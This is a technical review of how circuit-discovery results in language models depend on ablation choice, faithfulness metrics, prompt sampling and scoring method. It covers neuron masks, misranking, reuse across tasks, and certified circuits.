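Recovery measures the neurons' effect only on the task's own prompts, so even the neurons in a small mask may be equally important for something else. For example, when Singh and Krishna mean-ablated the 64 neurons that helped SARMAE with speckle, its reconstruction of clean images got worse.

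Finally, the circuit that people describe may differ from the mask that passed the test. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores, then picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. This is good evidence that the groups influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the 23 neurons could produce it without the other 234.

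## How the choice of ablation changes the result

The tests of neuron masks replaced ablated activations with averages in some studies, and with zeros or values from another input in others. Recovery depends on that choice as well as on the mask. Take a made-up model whose logit for "are" is $h_A + h_B$. Neuron A has an activation of 6 when the subject is plural and 4 when it is singular, so it averages 5. Neuron B signals that a verb comes next, and its activation is 8 on every prompt. On a plural prompt, the intact logit is 14. Suppose the mask keeps only A:

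| Replacement | A's replacement | B's replacement | Logit, both ablated | Logit, A kept | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Mean | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 1.00 |
| Value from a singular prompt | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 1.00 |

Under zero ablation, the neurons in the mask have to supply everything that makes "are" likely, but the mask excludes B, the neuron that makes a verb likely. In the other two tests, B's replacement equals its normal value, so ablating B changes nothing and A only has to supply the difference between plural and singular.

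### What each replacement removes

Zero ablation removes a neuron's whole contribution, including any constant part that later layers depend on. Zero is an ordinary value for a neuron that is usually off, but not for one whose activation is always far from zero. Zeroing many neurons of the second kind at once can put later layers in a state that never arises in normal use. A wrong answer from the model in that state is weak evidence against the circuit.

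Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference prompts and keeps what is constant. It usually stays closer to normal activations, though A never equals its mean of 5 on any prompt.

Resampling uses values that the model produced, but they carry information about the corrupted prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives the example of a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports a player plays. Mean-ablating the whole model leaves accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Resampling the whole model leaves it at 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names a player of a different sport, so the ablated parts promote a wrong answer. When only the parts outside the circuit were ablated, accuracy was also 0% under resampling but much higher under mean ablation. The researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport,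 not to find a complete circuit, so this failure doesn't refute their claim.

### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues got the 87% score for the hand-found indirect-object circuit by ablating whole heads, using mean values, and keeping each head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* varied these choices and found that each one changed the score.

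Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Edge ablation also removes non-circuit connections between kept heads, so on balance those connections probably reduce the model's preference for the right name. With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%. This is awkward because this version of the test is closest to the original claim, which was about particular connections at particular positions.

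Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. With mean ablation, scores rose steadily as the researchers averaged over more prompts. These findings are consistent because averaging over one prompt is the same as resampling, and a mean over a few prompts still contains traces of the names in them.

Scores were consistently lower when the test treated all token positions alike than when it followed the positions in the circuit's description. But for the docstring circuit in a four-layer model, restricting components to the specified positions could lower the score considerably, which suggests that they also contribute at other positions in the prompt. The result also depended on the prompt's wording, with the indirect-object circuit doing better on prompts that name the repeated person first ("John and Mary … John")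 than on prompts that name that person second.

Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. If Wang and colleagues had started with one of those combinations, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges.

The replacement value partly defines the task, so a more careful test can't always settle which score is right. For example, ACDC did poorly on a compiled Tracr model under resampling because the answer key came from zero ablation. That key included an edge that carries only token positions, which resampling leaves intact. With a key based on resampling, ACDC and edge versions of two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Both keys are valid, and choosing between them means deciding whether working out the positions is part of the task.

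### Averaging first or dividing first

Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. They could also have computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages. Here are three made-up prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |
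| Average | 2.70 | 2.33 | 383% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.33 / 2.70, or 86%, while the average of the ratios is 383%. Nearly all the difference comes from prompt 3, where the full model scores the right answer only slightly above the wrong one, so the denominator is tiny.

The same thing happens with the real circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, where averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher results and a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands. Averaging before calculating the percentage avoids these extremes but hides the spread. In the example, none of the three prompts has a result of 86%. Among the real prompts, the middle half of the results spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

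### Docstring circuits under mean ablation

Researchers often choose and test a circuit with the same kind of ablation, which can make the circuit dependent on that ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, August 2026), for example, trains a small add-on to the model's weights so that a behaviour can run through fewer edges between heads and MLP blocks. It prunes edges under resampling, which replaces their values with values from a corrupted prompt.

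On the docstring task, the model has to choose the right one of four argument names. Under resampling, the final circuits in the three models below were right at least 97% of the time. Senthil Kumar also tried mean ablation on docstring circuits of the sizes shown here:

| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Score under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
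| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

The scores appear to be accuracies. If so, 0.00 is worse than the 0.25 expected from guessing, and the first two circuits consistently ranked a wrong name above the correct one.

Senthil Kumar suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the kind of ablation as the test ablates a larger share of the edges. The three results fit this explanation, but they are too few to rule out another difference between the models as the cause. The extra training is probably not the main cause, because circuits from unmodified models were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of edges.

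This is a concern for neuron masks, which often keep an even smaller share of their candidates. Arora and colleagues found that neurons had an advantage over other units under both mean and zero ablation, but that doesn't show that a mask chosen under one kind of ablation would pass a test under the other.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Even a fixed testing procedure can pick the wrong circuit from a pair. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared circuits of equal size on two measures. The score measured closeness to the intact model by KL divergence on 100 prompts, not by the normalised recovery ratio. The behavioural measure was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts, except on the Greater-Than task, where it was how often the circuit's answer was a valid year. The behavioural measure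 always used resampling ablation, while the score used resampling, mean or zero ablation. A pair was called *misranked* if the circuit with the better score did worse on the behavioural measure.

The first experiment used no search algorithm. It took circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, or that were known by construction, and replaced some of their parts with parts from outside the circuit. On Greater-Than, resampling misranked 4.4% of the pairs of altered circuits, whereas zero ablation misranked 53.4%, no better than chance. In those misranked pairs, the higher-ranked circuit was right 25.5 percentage points less often than the other.

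Zero ablation can also rank a known correct circuit below an altered one. In one InterpBench model, it did so in 72% of comparisons, and the altered circuits it ranked higher agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often. Zero ablation isn't always the worst choice, though. When Geng and colleagues compared the hand-found indirect-object circuit with altered versions, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9%.

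They then ran ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP-IG and a learned edge mask, each with 30 random seeds, and compared the circuits that each method returned. These are the results over all four methods:

| Ablation used for the score | Pairs misranked, four tasks with hand-found circuits | Pairs misranked, ten InterpBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 12.0% |
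| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The comparison favours resampling because the behavioural measure also uses it. A circuit that works well with mean values but badly with resampled ones counts as worse here, even if nothing shows that resampling is the fairer test.

Many of the errors under resampling are also small. On the four tasks with hand-found circuits, the higher-ranked circuit in a misranked pair did worse by 0.9 to 2.0 points on average, depending on the method. With 100 test prompts and three resampled versions of each, one point is three answers out of 300, so some of these reversals could come from the choice of prompts. Changing the metric doesn't remove the problem. Under resampling, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of the same pairs and the probability difference misranked 17.6%. Sometimes all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher, but on these tasks, fewer than 1% of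 all comparisons were cases where they did so and that circuit was worse by five points or more.

The evidence for serious misranking is therefore strongest for zero and mean ablation. Under resampling, the score is reasonably reliable for large differences between circuits but unreliable for small ones. All these circuits consist of edges or heads, so we don't yet know how often the score misranks neuron masks.

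### Distorted inputs and the restoration test

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to *context distortion*. The units in a circuit keep running during the test, but ablation overwrites the inputs they receive from outside the circuit. A circuit that tolerates the replacement values can therefore score higher than one that contributes more to the intact model's behavior but needs a steady input from outside.

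To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals at some of the ablated connections, without changing the circuits, and checked whether the score now ranked the better circuit first. They searched for a suitable group of connections on one set of prompts and confirmed it on the other. This corrected the ranking for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked.

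Small restorations were often enough. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections worked. Each group holds the ablated inputs to one unit. The typical successful restoration at this level covered one group of 17 connections.

This is good evidence that the replaced inputs can determine which circuit ranks higher, but weaker evidence that distortion explains misranking in general. The search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, and all 100 pairs started out misranked, so the result doesn't show how often the same search would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Restored signals can also contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed, so Geng and colleagues offer restoration as a way to diagnose a bad ranking, not as a better score. They also acknowledge that agreement with the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit uses the model's mechanism.

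### Optimal ablation

One response to these problems is to look for the replacement value that does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which ablation can hurt a model. *Deletion* removes information about the current prompt, which is the purpose of the test. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, as when resampling gives the model signs of the wrong sport. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's activation with the constant that keeps the ablated model closest to the intact one:

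$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x;\,a)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output and $M(x; a)$ is its output when the component has the value $a$ on every prompt. There is no formula for $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a constant, which carries no information about the particular prompt, so it deletes as much information as zero or mean ablation. By definition, it also does no more damage than either of them or than resampling from randomly chosen prompts. Li and Janson ablated single heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. They attribute the rest of the damage from the other three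 methods to spoofing.

The choice of ablation also has a large effect on circuits. For indirect-object circuits with 1,000 edges, the best KL divergence with optimal constants was 32% lower than with values from matched prompts with different names, 62% lower than with means, and 88% lower than with resampling.

Optimal ablation also makes the hand-found circuit look better. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the hand-found one, while with the other kinds of ablation, circuits smaller than the hand-found one had divergences 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since the people who traced the circuit by hand had probably found the important parts. This argument assumes the hand-found circuit is reliable, but it has known gaps.

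An ablation that does less damage isn't always a more accurate test. Gradient descent adjusts the constants to make the reduced model work, so it may find values that put the kept units into a useful state that never occurs in the intact model. Learned masks have a similar weakness. The constants also need training data separate from the prompts used to measure the final score.

The best constants depend on which parts the circuit leaves out, so using them during the search in ACDC or edge attribution patching would require training new constants for every candidate circuit. With a finished neuron mask, researchers could train the constants just once.

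A simpler precaution is to test the finished mask with several kinds of ablation and report every result, which takes only a few extra runs of the model. If a mask passes under mean ablation but fails under zero ablation, it may lack the neurons that supply what all the prompts have in common. If it passes under mean ablation but fails under resampling, the neurons it keeps may have too weak an effect to overcome evidence for the wrong answer in the resampled activations.

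### A bounded alternative to recovery

The normalised score can mislead even when the replacement values are reasonable. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, so there were no other prompts to average over. They propose *normalised deviation faithfulness* (NDF), which measures how far the circuit is from the intact model in either direction:

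$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(1,\; \left|\frac{m(\text{intact}) - m(\text{circuit})}{m(\text{intact}) - m(\text{corrupted})}\right|\right)$$

Here $m(\text{corrupted})$ is the intact model's result on the corrupted question. The metric $m$ is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. These are their results for three marketing questions in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct:

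| Question | Intact | Corrupted | Circuit | Recovery | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 2, recovery is above 1 even though the circuit favours the right answer less strongly than the model does, at 0.09 against 0.17. A value above 1 usually means that the circuit favours it more strongly, but here the model does better on the corrupted question than on the original, which makes the denominator negative and reverses the meaning of the score.

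NDF always lies between 0 and 1. It penalises overshoot and undershoot equally, so an overshoot on one question can't cancel an undershoot on another when researchers average the scores. But it keeps the same denominator, so even a small error lowers the score a lot when the gap between the original and corrupted questions is small. Questions 1 and 3 both get 0.00, although the circuit is off by 0.14 on one and by 1.09 on the other.

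Accuracy can't replace these scores, because it doesn't measure how strongly the circuit's output favors an answer. In a coarser version of Senthil Kumar's experiment, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small was right 96% of the time but had a recovery of only 0.58. The indirect-object circuit in Gemma 3 1B was right 99.5% of the time and had a recovery of 1.23.

### What to report with a recovery figure

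*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that define an ablation test: the level of detail, whether the test ablates nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether the test ablates the circuit or everything else. It recommends matching the test to the claim, so that a circuit described as edges gets an edge test. A neuron mask keeps every connection between its neurons, so ablating whole neurons is the matching test. For a neuron mask, a reader needs to know:

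- which neurons were candidates, and which heads and other parts stayed on throughout;
- whether a neuron in the mask stayed on at every token or only at chosen positions;
- for mean ablation, which prompts supplied the averages and how many there were; for resampling, how the researchers paired the prompts and whether the other prompt had a different right answer;
- whether the test put corrupted values into a clean run or clean values into a corrupted run, since the latter lets clean information leave the circuit along connections outside it;
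- whether the researchers chose the mask under the same kind of ablation that they used to test it;
- the average metric for the intact model, for the mask and for the fully ablated baseline, in addition to the ratio;
- whether they averaged before dividing, and how much the result varied between prompts.

The three separate averages are especially useful because they show whether the denominator is small or negative, and they let a reader compute recovery the same way for two studies that defined it differently.

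## Whether circuits repeat across examples, samples and tasks

A recovery score describes one mask, chosen using one set of prompts. Calling that mask the circuit for a task assumes that other prompts for the same task would produce much the same mask, and that prompts for a different task would not. Researchers can check both assumptions by repeating the search on different data.

### Measuring overlap and reuse

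The usual way to compare two circuits is their *Jaccard overlap*, the number of units that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 neurons with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. Two random sets that each hold 10% of a model's units would have an overlap of about 0.05.

Li and Subramani also compared each prompt's own circuit with the mask for the whole task. As before, $C_i$ is the top $K$% of units on prompt $i$, and the mask $S_P$ holds the units that appear in at least a share $P$ of these circuits. *Reuse* is the average share of a prompt's circuit that lies in the mask:

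$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose four prompts have the circuits {A, D}, {A, D}, {A, D} and {A, C}. At $P$ = 50%, the mask is A and D. It covers all of the first three circuits and half of the fourth, so reuse is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

### Components repeat across prompts, neurons mostly don't

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false expressions, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as well as Qwen3 4B. For each task, they extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts and measured accuracy on 200 others. They did this for both whole components and MLP neurons, scoring each kind of unit with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP).

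These are the results at $K$ = 10% and $P$ = 50%:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Li and Subramani got the last two rows by zero-ablating the mask and leaving the rest of the model running. Necessity is how much more accuracy this loses than ablating a random set, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The experiment doesn't measure recovery, so it gives no evidence that any of these masks could produce the behaviour alone.

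The *specificity gap* compares a task's own mask with the masks of the other five tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ when task $B$'s mask is ablated. Then

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition mask costs addition 60 points and the other five masks cost it 25 points on average, the gap is 35.

Ablating a task's own neuron mask removed much more accuracy than ablating another task's mask, so the masks contain something particular to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the addition mask removed all accuracy on addition, and ablating a task's own mask removed 55–72% of the accuracy on the colour and science questions. But ablating other tasks' masks still removed 26–31% of the accuracy on these four tasks, so the masks are far from fully specific. Mean ablation gave the same overall pattern, with an average gap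 of 36.1 points between own-task and other-task masks for EAP-IG neurons.

The same neurons rarely recur, though. Each prompt's circuit holds between 23,000 and 35,000 neurons, depending on the model, and a reuse of 3.9% puts only about 900 to 1,400 of them in the mask. At $P$ = 75%, reuse is below 2%. The lenient cutoff may explain some of the low reuse. If a few hundred neurons account for most of a circuit's effect, as they did for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the rest of the top 10% may be ranked almost arbitrarily. But a stricter cutoff doesn't remove the problem, because neurons had much lower reuse than components at every $K$ from 1% to 30%.

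### How far the component results can be trusted

Li and Subramani conclude that component circuits aren't specific to their tasks. That conclusion is hard to avoid because EAP-IG selects mostly MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, its circuits hold about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks from those 26 must share at least 22. Zeroing almost every MLP block would probably ruin performance on any task, not just the one the circuit came from.

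The same problem makes the necessity scores less informative. Each matched random control had to come from outside the circuit, and in Gemma too few MLP blocks remain outside it to build one.

RelP's component circuits contain fewer MLP blocks and overlap less between tasks, yet their gap is only 5.4 points. Ablating them did little more damage than ablating random components, so little task-related damage could show up as a gap.

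Addition is a partial exception. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components in both circuits from those in only one, this time keeping only components that appeared on every prompt. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the shared components reduced accuracy the most.

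In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. The other two attend to whichever words matter for the task. This suggests that the shared components are general-purpose, although Li and Subramani didn't examine what the 14 MLP blocks do.

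### A mask that makes no difference

The indirect-object task breaks the pattern for neurons. Ablating its neuron mask left accuracy unchanged, so the mask was neither necessary nor specific.

A follow-up with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. At $P$ = 50%, the mask for the task contained 256 features, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the wording of the template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. A consensus rule would keep the template features and discard the ones that pick out the name. The same explanation could hold for neurons, though this evidence comes only from SAE features.

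Using SAE features instead of neurons raised mean reuse in the same model from 9.4% to 17.3%, but most of the increase came from addition, so it wasn't a general solution to low reuse. The specificity gap was similar for both, at 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for SAE features and 29.7% for neurons.

### The scoring method matters too

For a given task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. The EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the scoring method changed the component circuit more than changing the task did.

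The methods may disagree partly because they compute gradients on different inputs. RelP used the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averaged gradients over blends of the corrupted and clean prompts. Whatever the cause, a unit's absence from one method's mask is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Drawing the prompts again

A high reuse figure wouldn't guarantee that a new sample of prompts gives the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as an ordinary problem of sampling. If $S(e, x, x')$ is the effect of patching edge $e$ on one pair of prompts, researchers want its average over all the prompts that could represent the task:

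$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\big[S(e, x, x')\big]$$

They only have a finite sample, so they estimate $\mu_e$ by the sample average and pick the edges whose estimates are highest.

Méloux and colleagues first patched every edge exactly, one prompt at a time, which rules out gradient error. The exact effects still varied widely between prompts. Exact patching takes so much compute that they ran it only on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, so the finding may not hold for other tasks or larger models. Estimating the effects with gradients added more noise.

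Even when a unit's effect varies widely between prompts, the error in its average shrinks as the sample grows. But many units near the cutoff have nearly equal averages, so small errors can change which ones are kept. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.11, and each one's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 prompts and independent errors, the weaker edge would rank higher about one time in three. If the cutoff falls between them, a different sample of prompts can therefore produce a different circuit for the same model.

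Méloux and colleagues tested the whole procedure by drawing 100 new datasets from the original with replacement (the *bootstrap*) and searching for a circuit in each. They used agreement, indirect-object and Greater-Than prompts in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They also paraphrased prompts, varied the corruption, and replaced the mean score with the median. Small changes often led to very different circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report results from such resampling.

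### A more stable edge score

Some of this instability comes from EAP-IG's formula, which treats each activation as moving at a steady rate between the corrupted and clean prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), which weights each gradient by how far the activation really moves during that step:

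$$\text{CEAP score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Here $x^0, \dots, x^K$ are evenly spaced blends of the two prompts, $a^k$ is the activation at blend $k$, and $M$ is the metric. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1.0, and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, where the gradient is 0.2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6. CEAP gives 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, which is higher because nearly all the change happened where the gradient was high.

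Wu and colleagues prove that when the metric is a plain sum of separate branches, exact conductance ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, but exact integrated gradients may not. The proof doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays the same in a new sample.

A stability test compared CEAP with EAP-IG on four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. For each task, it used four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a set of about 10,000. Each method produced one circuit per sample, and the test measured the overlap between circuits in all six pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and sometimes more, with similar recovery. The comparison was run separately for each *template*, the fixed sentence pattern into which the prompts' words go.

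The template affected the circuit much more than the sample did. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia 160M.

Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because nobody can list every way of phrasing it. They also found that in models trained with sparse weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for different tasks. Sparsity therefore didn't clearly merge the templates' circuits into one.

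### One mechanism or several

There are two competing explanations for the low overlap between circuits within a task. Wu and colleagues take it to mean that the model uses redundant algorithms, with different ones for different templates. The other explanation is that different sets of parts carry out the same computation, which measuring overlap can't rule out because it only compares parts.

Rai, Geva and Yao argue that a model can use several mechanisms for one task, and that averaging over examples merges them into one circuit. When they mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about objects in boxes, 98% of the edges in the resulting circuit also appeared in at least one of the circuits found for each task separately. If prompts from a single task used two mechanisms, the usual procedure would also merge them, and the merged circuit's recovery could still be high.

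*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that the model has one mechanism, even though the search picks out different edges each time. A transformer has many redundant routes, and ACDC must keep some and delete others. Small differences in the data can change which routes it keeps without changing what the model computes.

The two explanations predict different results when researchers go beyond overlap. Suppose A and B are two kinds of prompt for the same task:

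| Test | If A and B use different mechanisms | If they share one mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit from A on B | it does badly | it does about as well as B's own circuit |
| Repeat the search on new prompts of kind A | the two A circuits overlap much more than A and B circuits do | they overlap little more than A and B circuits do |
| Add the edges found only for A to the edges common to both | they help mainly on A | they help on both |

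### Evidence for one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed only the words in the prompts. Each prompt lists five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. The study drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control that mixed all four. It ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with newly generated prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

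Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for two circuits from the same band. Across the five models, this gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency. A researcher who ran the search once per band would have seen the low overlap between bands but not the similarly low overlap within them.

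The researchers then added the edges found in just one band to those shared by all five conditions. If the added edges did something special for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. Their average benefit on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of their benefit on the condition they came from, depending on the model. The remaining advantage was at most 0.03 in accuracy and was no longer statistically significant with mean ablation instead of resampling.

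In the four larger models, edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of separate computations. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found that circuits had different edges but transferred broadly.

To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components in six of these models, and the tests detected the difference.

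### Evidence for several mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao changed the structure of the prompts, writing 32 variants of four tasks, such as the indirect-object task with two people or three. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then compared variants in pairs, running each variant's circuit on the other. A circuit failed to transfer if it recovered less than the other variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction only and 7 in neither.

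The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because such failures are hard to explain by one circuit being larger or more complete. Four of the pairs are variants of the indirect-object task, and three are variants of the task about objects in boxes.

The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a recovery of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The model might use a different mechanism for later objects, or the same one with extra parts that the first circuit lacks.

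*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that circuit size alone can make transfer asymmetric. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The paper attributes this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the other circuits' edges. Rai, Geva and Yao's test might well have classed it as one-way transfer. In the agreement study, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, the asymmetry disappeared or reversed.

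Overlap predicted transfer poorly in Rai, Geva and Yao's data. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

Their remedy, clustering prompts by attribution scores before looking for circuits, worked best in the clearest cases, the seven pairs that failed both ways. In all seven, it largely put the two variants in different clusters. The clusters' circuits then specialised clearly in four of these pairs and weakly in a fifth, while random splits of the same data produced such specialisation in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants, which they wouldn't know for a new task.

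### What this means for neuron masks

The two sets of results are compatible, because one study changed the words and the other changed the structure of the task. The evidence favours one mechanism when only word frequency changes, and several mechanisms in at least a few cases where the structure changes. Most structural changes fall between these cases. Wu and colleagues found low overlap between templates, but this could reflect either one mechanism or several until someone systematically runs each template's circuit on the others.

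All the transfer tests used edges between components, and none compared neuron masks in this way. Both explanations for the very low reuse of neurons therefore remain possible, and a third is that the model follows the same steps on every prompt but uses different neurons to represent the content. A neuron that represents the name "Mary" would matter only when Mary is in the prompt. Likewise, each arithmetic neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found matters only for sums that fit its pattern, so reuse should be low even if the model solves every sum by combining heuristics in the same way.

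### Keeping only what survives resampling

If instability comes from units near the cutoff, one remedy is to leave those units out. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a voting procedure that works with any discovery method:

1. Make a smaller dataset by deleting each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the discovery method on what remains and record which units it selects.
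3. Repeat with new random deletions, 1,000 times in their experiments.
4. Certify a unit as *in* if the method selects it with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, and as *out* if it leaves the unit out with a probability above $\tau$. Otherwise, *abstain*.

The probabilities are estimates, so the procedure uses a lower bound with 99.9% confidence. The final circuit contains only units certified for inclusion. At $\tau$ = 0.95, a unit selected in 99% of runs would be included, and one selected in 70% would be left out as undecided.

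Each vote here comes from a whole dataset, rather than from a single prompt as in Li and Subramani's consensus rule. A neuron with a large effect on a quarter of the prompts would fail a 50% consensus under their rule, but it could be certified here if its average effect is high in nearly every random subset.

### What the certificate covers

The guarantee concerns small edits to the dataset, where an edit means adding, deleting or replacing one example. According to the theorem in *Certified Circuits*, a certified decision stays the same after any $r$ edits, with

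$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

For image models, Anani and colleagues used $p_{\text{del}}$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.95. These values make the fraction 1.17, so $r$ = 1 and the guarantee covers a change to one example. Random deletion makes this guarantee possible because it leaves each example out of 60% of the runs. Replacing an example can affect only the other 40%, so a unit's share of the votes can change by at most 0.4.

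The formula supports a slightly weaker guarantee than the theorem states. It ensures that a certified unit keeps its majority after an edit to the examples, but not that the unit stays certified. If a unit's share is 0.96 and one replaced example lowers it by the full 0.4, the new share is 0.56. That is still a majority, but it is below the 0.95 threshold, so a new run would abstain and drop the unit from the circuit. Units on which the procedure first abstained have no guarantee and could enter the circuit after an edit, so the circuit may change.

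Larger values of $r$ require more deletion. At 59, the largest value Anani and colleagues report, the formula requires deleting nearly 99% of the examples in each run, whatever the threshold, which only works with a large dataset. The model can process each example once and reuse the results, so the total computation is about 2.4 times that of an ordinary search.

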